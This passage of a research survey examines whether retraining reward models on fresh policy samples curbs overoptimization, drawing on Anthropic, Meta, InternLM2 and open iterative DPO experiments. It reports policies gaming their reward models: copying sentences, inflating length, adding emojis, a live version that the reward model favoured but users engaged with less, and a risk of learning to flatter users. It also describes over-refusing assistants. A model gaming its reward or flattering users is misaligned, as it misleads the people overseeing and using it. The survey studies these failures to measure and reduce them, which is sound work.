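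Stiennon and colleagues used their third-generation reward model to make one of the first measurements of overoptimization with human judges. They trained policies against it with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. The published sweep covers only this reward model, so it does not show how much of the problem the fourth generation fixed.

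A second comparison comes closer. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries from the SFT policy and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, using both an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and the final one. They discuss ROUGE, which peaked sooner and much lower than any of the reward models, but do not claim a difference between the two generations of reward model. Best-of-n answers also stay close to the starting policy. Keeping the best of 2,048 moves the policy at most about 6.6 nats, by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so this test would miss most of the benefit of labelling answers from a policy far from its start.

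Even if the final reward model had clearly performed better, it would have been hard to attribute the improvement to fresh policy samples. Stiennon and colleagues chose which policies to sample by what "seemed best at the time", and later reward models also had cleaner data and better training settings. The extra labels probably had little effect on accuracy. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so going from 47,000 to 65,000 labels should add about half a point.

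Unlike simulated labellers, people can change their standards over time. To control for this, the researchers included the same type of comparison in most batches, between summaries from the SFT policy and human-written ones. The win rate in these pairs stayed constant within noise, which suggests that the labellers' standards did not drift over the months.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

The most complete test with human labels is now more than four years old. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to it about anything they liked, saw two replies at every turn, and chose the more helpful one. (A separate dataset, for harmlessness, worked the other way round.)

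Bai and colleagues wanted to retrain because their reward models were less reliable at high scores. Across all the helpfulness data, the Bradley–Terry formula's predictions matched people's choices very well. But when the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, accuracy dropped as the threshold rose. They suggest this happened because good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two good replies tend to have similar scores. More data can fix the shortage, but similar scores aren't an error.

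In another experiment, the researchers split the labels in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Models trained on halves of the same dataset may share mistakes, so the gap between the training reward and human judgement was probably larger.

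Bai and colleagues' remedy, which they call iterated online RLHF, was the usual retraining loop, with crowdworkers talking to the latest policies. They ran it for about five weeks and deployed a new policy roughly every week. Each week's policy was a new model, and the reward model learned from old and new pairs together. Wolf and colleagues' best configuration, three years later, shared both features. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, from different weeks and different points in training, to keep the new pairs diverse.

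The helpfulness labels came from three sources:

| Dataset | Where the replies came from | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, fine-tuned to act as if a prompt full of good example conversations came first | 44,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n from the starting model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 |
| Online | The weekly RLHF policies | 22,000 |

Best-of-16 sampling moves a policy at most about 1.8 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. The RLHF policies moved much further, though usually less than 100 nats, so only the online data could contain the kinds of replies that PPO produces late in training.

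### The equal-size experiment

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online model to the one trained on the first two datasets alone. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, because the online model also had a dataset about 20% larger, four PPO passes over each batch of samples instead of one, and a reward model that could process 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024.

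Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with two 52-billion-parameter policies, both trained only for helpfulness. One reward model learned from the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other learned from about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data, so the totals matched. The training settings were identical. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots from both runs, and Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo scores.

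Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The paper plots the Elo curves for this comparison, the best-known measurement of retraining with human labels, but doesn't give the difference between them as a number. For scale, Ziegler and colleagues' 64% win rate on Reddit summaries corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

The result shows that having more labels can't explain the whole benefit of the newer data. It is less clear how much retraining on the policy's own samples helped, because only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. Another third, 15,000 pairs, came from best-of-n sampling on the starting model, which needs no policy training or weekly loop. If those pairs produced most of the gain, a developer could have gotten it without any of the rounds. A third run, on a mixture of base and best-of-n data, would have separated the effect of the best-of-n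 data from that of the RLHF samples.

Bai and colleagues also didn't hold the pool of crowdworkers fixed, and they expect that its quality probably improved during the project. Better labels in the later batches would help the mixture regardless of which policy's replies people were labelling. The prompts differed too, since each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset, plus some machine-written ones.

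The two reward models were trained on equal numbers of labels, but the dataset with online pairs took more labelling to produce. The replies in its 15,000 online pairs came from policies trained with earlier reward models, which had themselves been trained on tens of thousands of earlier labels. A team starting from nothing with a budget of 44,000 labels would have had to use weaker policies for its later batches, and might have seen a smaller gain. The experiment also doesn't break the gain down by week, so we can't tell whether retraining on human labels reaches a plateau like the one Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds.

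### Harder pairs

The final reward model, trained on everything, picked the reply that people preferred in 74% of held-out base pairs, 70% of rejection-sampling pairs and 67% of online pairs. The pairs get harder from one set to the next, so even a perfect reward model would lose accuracy, and the decline does not show that retraining failed. If every pair in a set had the same score difference and people chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, 74% would mean a difference of 1.05 points and 67% a difference of 0.71. Measuring the effect of retraining would require comparing the final reward model with an older one on the same online pairs, but Bai and colleagues give these figures only for the final model.

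People also agree less as policies improve. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the best labellers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary from the SFT policy and one written by a person. The least proficient labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from the same RL policy. The researchers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 80% to about 65%, so labeller skill doesn't fully explain the drop.

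As a rough calculation, if the agreement rate is the chance that a label is right, a label that is right 85% of the time carries about 0.39 bits of information about which answer is better, and one that is right 65% of the time carries about 0.07. It would therefore take about six of the less accurate labels to match one of the more accurate ones. This overstates the cost of labelling fresh samples, because labels on easy pairs often repeat what the reward model has already learned. Still, experiments with a simulated labeller that never errs leave out the extra cost of less accurate labels, which increases as policies get better.

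Asking several people about each pair helps somewhat. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs.

### Scores that still run ahead of people

Bai and colleagues retrained weekly, and their policies improved during training, but by significantly less than the reward model predicted. They measured this by having crowdworkers compare snapshots from the final training run, then comparing the resulting Elo scores with the reward model's predictions, where one reward point equals about 174 Elo points.

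Some of that overestimate comes from the way the two numbers were measured. The reward model's prediction came from held-out prompts, where the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation conducted by other models. The crowdworkers talked to the snapshots directly from the first message. Converting scores to Elo adds another problem because it assumes that score differences add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2 points, A should beat B 88% of the time, B should beat C equally often, and A should beat C 98% of the time. A's actual advantage over C is probably smaller.

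To separate these effects, Bai and colleagues computed four versions of the Elo curve:

| Version | Conversations | What decides the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Average reward model score |
| Mean score | Crowdworkers' own | Average reward model score |
| Ranking | Crowdworkers' own | Which reply the reward model prefers in each pair |
| Human | Crowdworkers' own | Which reply the crowdworker preferred |

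Moving from the naive prediction to the mean score changes only the conversations, and it closed a significant part of the gap. Moving from the mean score to the ranking made no significant difference, so exaggerated score sizes were not the main problem. The remaining gap was between the reward model's choices and the crowdworkers' choices on the same pairs of replies, which is a real failure of the reward model. The paper shows the split as curves and gives no percentages.

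If a study takes its proxy scores from one set of prompts and its human verdicts from another, some of the proxy–gold gap it reports will come from the difference in prompts, and retraining the reward model can't remove that part. Bai and colleagues ran this analysis only for their final online models. They didn't report the same four curves for a static reward model, so their paper shows that newer data improved the policy but not whether the gap narrowed.

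### When people label the wrong thing

Fresh labels only help if the labellers are judging what the developers care about. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, the online summarizer trained with 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time on the two datasets, yet they liked the first three sentences of the article even better. The researchers concluded that many labellers were checking for copying, a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate.

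Retraining the reward model 19 times did not stop the policy from copying sentences, because labellers rewarded copying in every new batch. They judged the online policy's summaries much better than the offline policy's, but the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. Copying did have a benefit, since copied sentences are usually true and the researchers found that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

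For their next project, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers more thoroughly, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs from the SFT policy, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Bai and colleagues ran into a different version of the problem with harmlessness. They had asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and pick the more harmful reply, so they collected many examples of bad behaviour but almost none of a skilful response to a dangerous request. A flat refusal already scored near the top. At an earlier stage, many policies overreacted and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

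More rounds of asking labellers for the worst reply would not have helped much, because a labeller has no basis for choosing between two refusals. The weekly online data contained no harmlessness comparisons. The team eased the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask for the best reply in future.

### Since 2024

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published another experiment that compares a retrained reward model with a static one using the same number of labels for each, all from people. Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, but it was building a chat system and did not run this kind of controlled test.

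Most recent controlled studies don't use human labellers. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model instead, as did *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024). That paper's reasons are that human labels are costly and may be inconsistent if different people label different batches. Such inconsistency also complicates Anthropic's result.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) is the closest thing to a newer human test. Its human raters compared policies trained on fresh samples with policies trained by the same methods on a fixed dataset. However, a language model supplied the training labels, and the methods, which include DPO, train directly on preference pairs without a reward model. The experiment therefore tests the effect of fresh samples but can't show what refitting a reward model adds.

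Outside researchers would also struggle to repeat the older work on a current model. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated in 2026) that the need for on-policy preference data "is not well documented", and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

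## Successive reward models in deployed chat systems

Companies that run chat products have collected more human comparisons, over more rounds, than research groups have. Their technical reports are the best record of what happens when a team keeps retraining its reward model for months. But these deployments are poor experiments, because product teams make every change they think will help at the same time and have little reason to keep an old reward model in use for comparison.

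### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models, in 2023. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected labels on the latest models' answers because the team expected a reward model to lose accuracy quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

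The annotators worked in weekly batches, which grew throughout the project:

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

Wolf and colleagues' batches were all the same size, so each enlarged the dataset by a smaller share than the last. Meta partly avoided this by labelling more each week. Its fourteenth batch enlarged the dataset by about a fifth, compared with a thirteenth if all its batches had been the same size.

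Each later label was probably less useful. As the models improved, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. The final helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but in only 54.7% of the closest pairs.

Meta trained five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, from these labels. For the early versions, the team used rejection sampling, which meant sampling n answers to each prompt and fine-tuning the policy on the one the reward model scored highest. After V4, the team added PPO on top of rejection sampling. Each version started again from the base model, as Wolf and colleagues' best runs later did, but learned from answers that earlier versions had generated.

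### Who judged the progress

Three kinds of judge compared Llama 2's chat models with ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5:

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 1,586 for safety, 584 for helpfulness | Above 50% on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters, three per prompt | Over 4,000 for helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses for the 70B model |

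Llama 2 did less well with judges further removed from its training. Touvron and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the model a smaller lead than their own reward models did. Human raters preferred Llama 2 in about 53% of cases, excluding ties. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, since the human test had none on coding or reasoning. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately, and least when the two models were close in quality.

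To save money, Meta used the latest reward models to pick the best candidate at each step and asked people to check only the major versions. The evidence of progress between versions therefore comes mostly from the scores that the policy was trained to raise, and part of the rise in win rate from V1 to V5 on those scores could be overoptimization.

Testers who tried to provoke unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.8 times per person per hour at first, and 0.45 times after several rounds of testing and refinement. But the team also improved safety with handwritten example answers and special instructions during training, so the reward model accounts for only part of the drop.

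### No divergence, and a loss of rhyme

To check for overoptimization, Touvron and colleagues also scored their models with a more general reward model trained on open datasets, and looked for cases where its scores diverged from those of their own reward model. They had "not yet observed any such divergence", and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it.

This is weak evidence for retraining. Meta gives no figures for the check, and its reward models were also trained partly on open datasets, so the check might share their mistakes. Another possible explanation is that Meta never optimized the policy very hard. Keeping the best of even 100 answers moves a policy by at most about 3.6 nats. The PPO stage ran for only 200 to 400 iterations, and Meta stopped it early based on held-out prompts. A reward model that was never retrained might have stayed accurate under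 such mild training.

The clearest failure was in poetry, where V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team noticed this by reading its output. Until then, the team had fine-tuned each version only on answers sampled from the previous one. From then on, it added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no numbers. The problem was in the policy's training examples, so the episode doesn't show whether old preference labels help a reward model.

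Touvron and colleagues did not design the five versions to isolate the effect of retraining the reward model. Between V1 and V5 they greatly increased the number of labels, deliberately moved annotators to harder prompts, changed which samples the policy learned from, and introduced a technique that helped the model remember instructions over a long conversation. They also added PPO after V4, so even the change from V4 to V5 has at least two possible explanations. Isolating the effect would require training a late version against an early reward model with everything else unchanged, and they report no such run.

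### Llama 3 and InternLM2

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the six rounds Meta ran for its next generation. After each round, Meta deployed several models for annotation and sampled two answers to each prompt, from two different models. It trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. Annotators again got harder prompts as the model improved, and Meta discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was only slightly better.

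The reward model played a smaller role in Llama 3 than in Llama 2. It picked the best of 10 to 30 answers for fine-tuning, which shifts a policy by at most about 2.4 nats of KL divergence per round. The team then used DPO, mostly on the latest batches of preference pairs. It had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better, especially at following instructions.

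A policy trained this way has little opportunity to exploit its reward model, so Llama 3 provides little evidence of how well retraining corrects such exploitation. Meta's account of the six rounds includes no scores, but there is a hint that the reward model remained imperfect. The team filtered training examples using both the reward model and ratings from a Llama model, and the two often disagreed. The team kept examples that either one rated highly. Habits such as overusing emojis and constantly apologizing also appeared in the early rounds, and the team removed them with handwritten rules.

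InternLM2, an open model from China, went through three rounds of RLHF with PPO. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) divides the reward model updates into a fast path and a slow path. On the slow path, professional annotators compared answers from the SFT policy and from early and late stages of PPO. Labeling took so long that each round could use only labels on earlier models' answers. On the fast path, the developers looked for a way the policy was exploiting the reward model, built 20 to 100 pairs of early and late answers to expose it, and added these to the reward model's training data.

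The developers found that so few pairs were enough to stop the reward model from rewarding that trick, which is surprising because the full dataset held up to 2.4 million pairs. Perhaps a few examples were enough because nothing else in the data was relevant to the trick. Baldo and colleagues' much larger patch suggests a limit, however, since their next policy mostly learned different bad behaviors. The InternLM2 developers give no score for a policy trained without the patches, so it is unknown how much true quality the patches recovered.

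To handle differences in score scale between successive reward models, the team also added a term to the training loss that holds all scores between −5 and 5. This let the team keep the same PPO settings from round to round.

### Accuracy on later batches

Touvron and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that reward models lose accuracy as the policy changes. A later Meta project measured this loss. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The final versions build on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Between September and December 2024, the team trained four reward models, each on all the labels collected up to a given date, and tested each model on all four batches of labels.

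Each cell gives two accuracies. The left one is for "static" data, where annotators judged the last reply in a finished conversation. The right one is for "interactive" data, where annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies turn by turn.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
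| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

On batches that came after its training, a reward model was right about 55–60% of the time for static chats and close to chance for interactive ones. Once it had trained on a batch, it did about as well on that batch as on any other. Accuracy on the December batch rose from 61.9% to 74.2% for static chats and from 54.6% to 66.9% for interactive ones after the model trained on it.

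Bai and colleagues' figures lacked this comparison because they covered only the final reward model. Here the newest model scores as well on the December pairs as on the September ones, so the December pairs weren't too hard or too noisy to learn, and the older models hadn't learned what those pairs required.

However, the September model did about equally badly on all three later batches. If its accuracy fell because the policy was gradually moving away from the old data, it should have done worse in December than in October. Nie and colleagues think that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The product was also changing, since the characters began to generate images that September and the annotators' questions changed with new features and newly discovered faults. A fresh batch may have differed for reasons that had little to do with reinforcement learning. The team kept the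 conversations for some of its other tests separate from the training data but does not say whether it did so for the accuracy table. Any overlap would inflate the scores on batches a model had already seen.

Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect of a moving policy in a toy problem where the policy picks points on a plane and every point's true reward is known. A reward model that was accurate on the first policy's points soon became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Refitting the reward model on reweighted old pairs restored its accuracy near the current policy. Three iterations came close to the best possible result, while ordinary PPO stalled. But the reward model had only four hidden units, so its size may explain much of the failure, as in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation.

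People's preferences can also change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study that asked participants for their preferences over several sessions and trained models to predict them. For one group, the models' errors grew significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions, even though no policy was involved. Such changes probably explain little of Meta's results. One reward model agreed with the annotators about 74% of the time on both the September and the December batch, which would be very unlikely if their preferences had reversed.

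Label noise makes all these accuracies hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair and trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy barely changed when tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, from 59.01% to 59.02%, but rose from 66.84% to 70.86% on unanimous pairs. A developer who collects a single label per pair could therefore improve a reward model by retraining it and see almost no change in its test score.

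### What the reward model predicted and what people preferred

Before the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues asked people to compare each new version with the previous one and recorded how often their reward model preferred the new version. Few published experiments compare a reward model with human judgement this directly over several rounds.

| Version | Reward model: wins against previous version | People: wins against previous version | People: wins against GPT-4o |
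|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 53.6% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| V3 | 56.5% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| V4 | 57.4% | 50.2% | 39.6% |
| V5 | 57.6% | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| V6 | 56.2% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| V7 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 46.2% |

On average, the versions scored 6.3 points above an even split when rated by the reward model and 1.3 points above when rated by people. This gap was present in every version, peaking at 7.2 points at V4 and narrowing to 4.0 by V7.

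Small differences between the reward model's verdicts and human verdicts add up over several versions. The Bradley–Terry formula can chain the results together, starting from V2's 38.5% win rate against GPT-4o. Chaining the reward model's verdicts on the later versions predicts that V7 would beat GPT-4o about 71% of the time. Chaining the human verdicts predicts about 45%, close to the 46.2% V7 won when people compared it with GPT-4o directly.

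Some of that excess may not be overoptimization. People's choices are partly random, which pulls their win rates towards 50%, while a reward model always makes the same choice for the same pair. People also judged live chats with the characters, while the reward model scored replies to a fixed set of prompts. The same mismatch widened Bai and colleagues' gap.

The gains in this table don't shrink from round to round. V5, the fourth of the six steps, improved most against GPT-4o. But better rewards can't explain all of the gains. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, jumped from 72.3% in V2 to 80.3% in V3, which looks more like the result of a change of base model.

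### Live tests and the 65% rule

After the launch, Meta tested each new version by giving it to randomly chosen users for a week while others kept the existing one. "Breadth" is how regularly the average user engaged with the characters, and "depth" is how much the users who engaged interacted with them. The table gives the change in each, with approximate 95% intervals. It also gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the new version, separately for conversations with real users and internal conversations.

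| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user chats | Reward model win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, Aug 2024 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9, Sep | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10, Sep | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11, Oct | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12, Nov | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
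| V13, Jan 2025 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14, Feb | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15, Mar | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

By Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight versions improved both measures, although they write that seven did. Only four improved both by more than the statistical uncertainty. The gains go up and down, with no steady decline.

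V12 is a clear case of overoptimization in a live product. The reward model's preference for it on user chats was the strongest for any version, yet users engaged slightly less. This happened despite eleven earlier versions and fresh labels collected along the way. The team concluded that the policy had moved into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and decided that for later versions the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also stopped using predictions of user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as a direct reward, because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and a policy could have learned to flatter.

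The guard doesn't fit the team's results very well. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to it, but V14 reached 68.1% on user chats and had the largest breadth gain. V11, which came before the rule, was also above 65% and did very well. Across the eight versions, the correlation between the user-chat win rate and the live gain is about 0.5 for breadth and 0.1 for depth, but eight versions are too few to read much into either. V12 stands out more clearly for the disagreement between its two win rates, which differ by 27 points, compared with 11 for V14, the next largest case. The team also treats such a disagreement as a warning sign, and it may be more useful than the guard, though a single failure can't establish a rule.

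Retraining the reward model probably contributed little to the live gains in V9 and V10. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in V9, which was that version's entire breadth gain. V10's total breadth gain was 2.1%, mainly from letting the model offer images unprompted. In a separate test, switching the training algorithm from online DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%.

Another controlled test varied the freshness of the training prompts, but not of the labels. Starting from the same checkpoint, the team trained one policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations and another on prompts from earlier models' conversations. The fresher prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Five of the eight full releases gained less depth than that. Part of the gain from each round may therefore come from training on new conversations, which a developer can collect without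 paying anyone to label them.

The conversations can also introduce faults that no reward model will fix. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

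Engagement is also a questionable measure of quality, because a character that people find hard to stop talking to scores well whether or not the conversation benefits them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that users change their prompts in response to a model, so a new version can score higher by leading people to ask for things it does well, without answering any given prompt better. Users may also try a new model more at first out of novelty, or need time to discover what it can do, so a one-week test could err in either direction.

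### A plateau without a new reward model

Wolf and colleagues' gains levelled off at about the third round, as did those of a live system at Alibaba that never retrained a reward model. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to suggest follow-up questions in a shopping assistant. For the reward, they prompted a larger language model to check whether each suggestion was answerable, factual and informative. In each round, they trained further on the real customer queries for which the policy's suggestions varied most in quality.

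The share of queries for which every suggestion passed all the checks rose from 76.9% before these rounds to 86.1% after them, and stopped improving after the third round. When the team used all the unclicked queries instead of the difficult ones, the share reached 81.6%. Another language model judged the suggestions in this test, and it agreed with human annotators on 90.4% of a sample of 500. In live use, the final model increased chat activity by 6.81% over a version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

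The judge's prompt isn't strictly fixed, because newly discovered failures can be added to it as examples. But the rounds in this system mainly changed which queries the policy trained on, and they still produced gains that faded after three rounds. A plateau at that point therefore doesn't show that a reward model has caught up with its policy.

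## Open pipelines that repeat sampling, with and without a new reward model

Many open projects train a policy on its own fresh answers over several rounds, as Alibaba's team did, without ever retraining the reward model. They call this "iterative RLHF" or "online RLHF", which are also the usual names for the full loop. The difference is in how each round's answers get their scores:

- With a fixed reward model, developers train one model at the start, and it labels every later batch.
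- With a refitted reward model, the labels on new answers come from another source, and developers retrain the reward model on them before the policy trains again.

Pipelines with and without a new reward model are both called iterative online RLHF, which causes confusion. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) defines the term as fitting a reward model, in every round, to all the human labels collected so far. Its evidence that this works includes *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a recipe that never updates its reward model.

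### One reward model for every batch

Dong and colleagues, at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, wanted a recipe for training on fresh samples that outside researchers could repeat. They couldn't afford human labellers, so they trained a reward model on about 850,000 public preference pairs to label the samples instead. People had labelled about a third of those pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labelled the rest.

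They trained the policy with DPO, which rests on the exponential tilting formula turned around:

r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each answer, and DPO fits this implied reward to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each of the three iterations went like this:

1. The current policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, half of them with more random sampling.
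2. The reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair.
3. DPO trained the policy on all the pairs so far, continuing from the latest policy but measuring the KL penalty from the SFT policy.

None of these steps changes the reward model. The policy's implied reward does change, but the policy learns only from the fixed model's labels, so it cannot correct that model's mistakes.

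The team tested the resulting policy on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own answers, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes similar comparisons on 500 harder prompts but doesn't adjust for length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the policy's answers out of 10.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
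|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 5.6% | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8.17 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% | 8.46 |

Dong and colleagues plotted the scores after each iteration but gave no numbers, so it is hard to say how fast the gains shrank. Their offline baseline trained for one pass on an existing dataset, Nectar, while the iterative policy trained for two passes on pairs that the reward model had labelled. The iterative policy's 9-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 could therefore come from the fresh samples, the labels or the extra training.

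Iterating also made the answers longer. The reward model's scores correlated only slightly with length, at 0.06 on average, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, another public reward model, but the trained policy still wrote much longer answers than the SFT policy. Dong and colleagues write that iterating amplifies the length bias, though they don't give the length after each iteration.

They countered it by subtracting 0.001 points per character from the reward. The average length on Arena-Hard fell from 656 to 382. The win rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 29.1% to 22.1% on Arena-Hard.

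### Iterating on the same labels

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to about 4,700 prompts. Offline DPO trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy directly on these labels. Iterative DPO fitted a reward model of the same size to the same labels, then used it, unchanged, to pick the best and worst of eight fresh answers per prompt. Each of the three iterations used a third of the prompts.

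They also repeated the experiment after flipping 30% or 45% of the labels at random. The table gives the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

| Policy | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −1.21 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 2 | 1.20 | 0.39 | −1.51 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 3 | 1.71 | 0.82 | −1.50 |

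With clean labels, the iterative policy overtook the offline one only in the third iteration. The second iteration added 1.04 points and the third 0.51.

Iterating helps here, which is odd because both methods start from the same labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that a separate reward model learns preferences better than a policy's implied reward does. In their tests, the reward model matched the true preference probabilities more closely and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers. They then trained a policy offline on a blend of the original labels and the reward model's predicted probabilities. It gained 1.39 points without any fresh samples, about a third of the improvement from offline DPO to the last iteration.

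With 45% of the labels flipped, an answer with a one-point lead wins about 52% of the time instead of 73%, so the reward model had little to learn from. Iterating on its labels made the policy worse, and by the third iteration it won only 17% of comparisons with the starting policy. Offline DPO stayed slightly better than the starting policy. No version of the experiment refit the reward model, so the results don't show whether fresh labels would have stopped the decline.

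### Refitting on every past comparison

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, retrained the reward model on new policy samples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on about 700,000 public preference pairs, served as ground truth and labelled the new answers in place of people.

The learned model in this experiment reads two answers together and predicts which one wins, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately. It can therefore represent circular preferences that separate scores can't, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

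The 7-billion-parameter policy went through three iterations. In each, it wrote four answers per prompt, and a tournament picked the best to pair with another of its answers. The team then trained a new preference model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its initial checkpoint. They trained the policy against the new model with self-play IPO, a relative of DPO in which the policy writes its own pairs during training and the preference model labels them. Keeping all the data and restarting the policy were also the best choices in Wolf and colleagues' four-round study.

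On 3,000 held-out prompts, the ground-truth model compared each policy with one trained by offline IPO:

| Policy | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12% | 4.6% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.3% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.4% |
| Online, with refitting | 78% | 17.7% |

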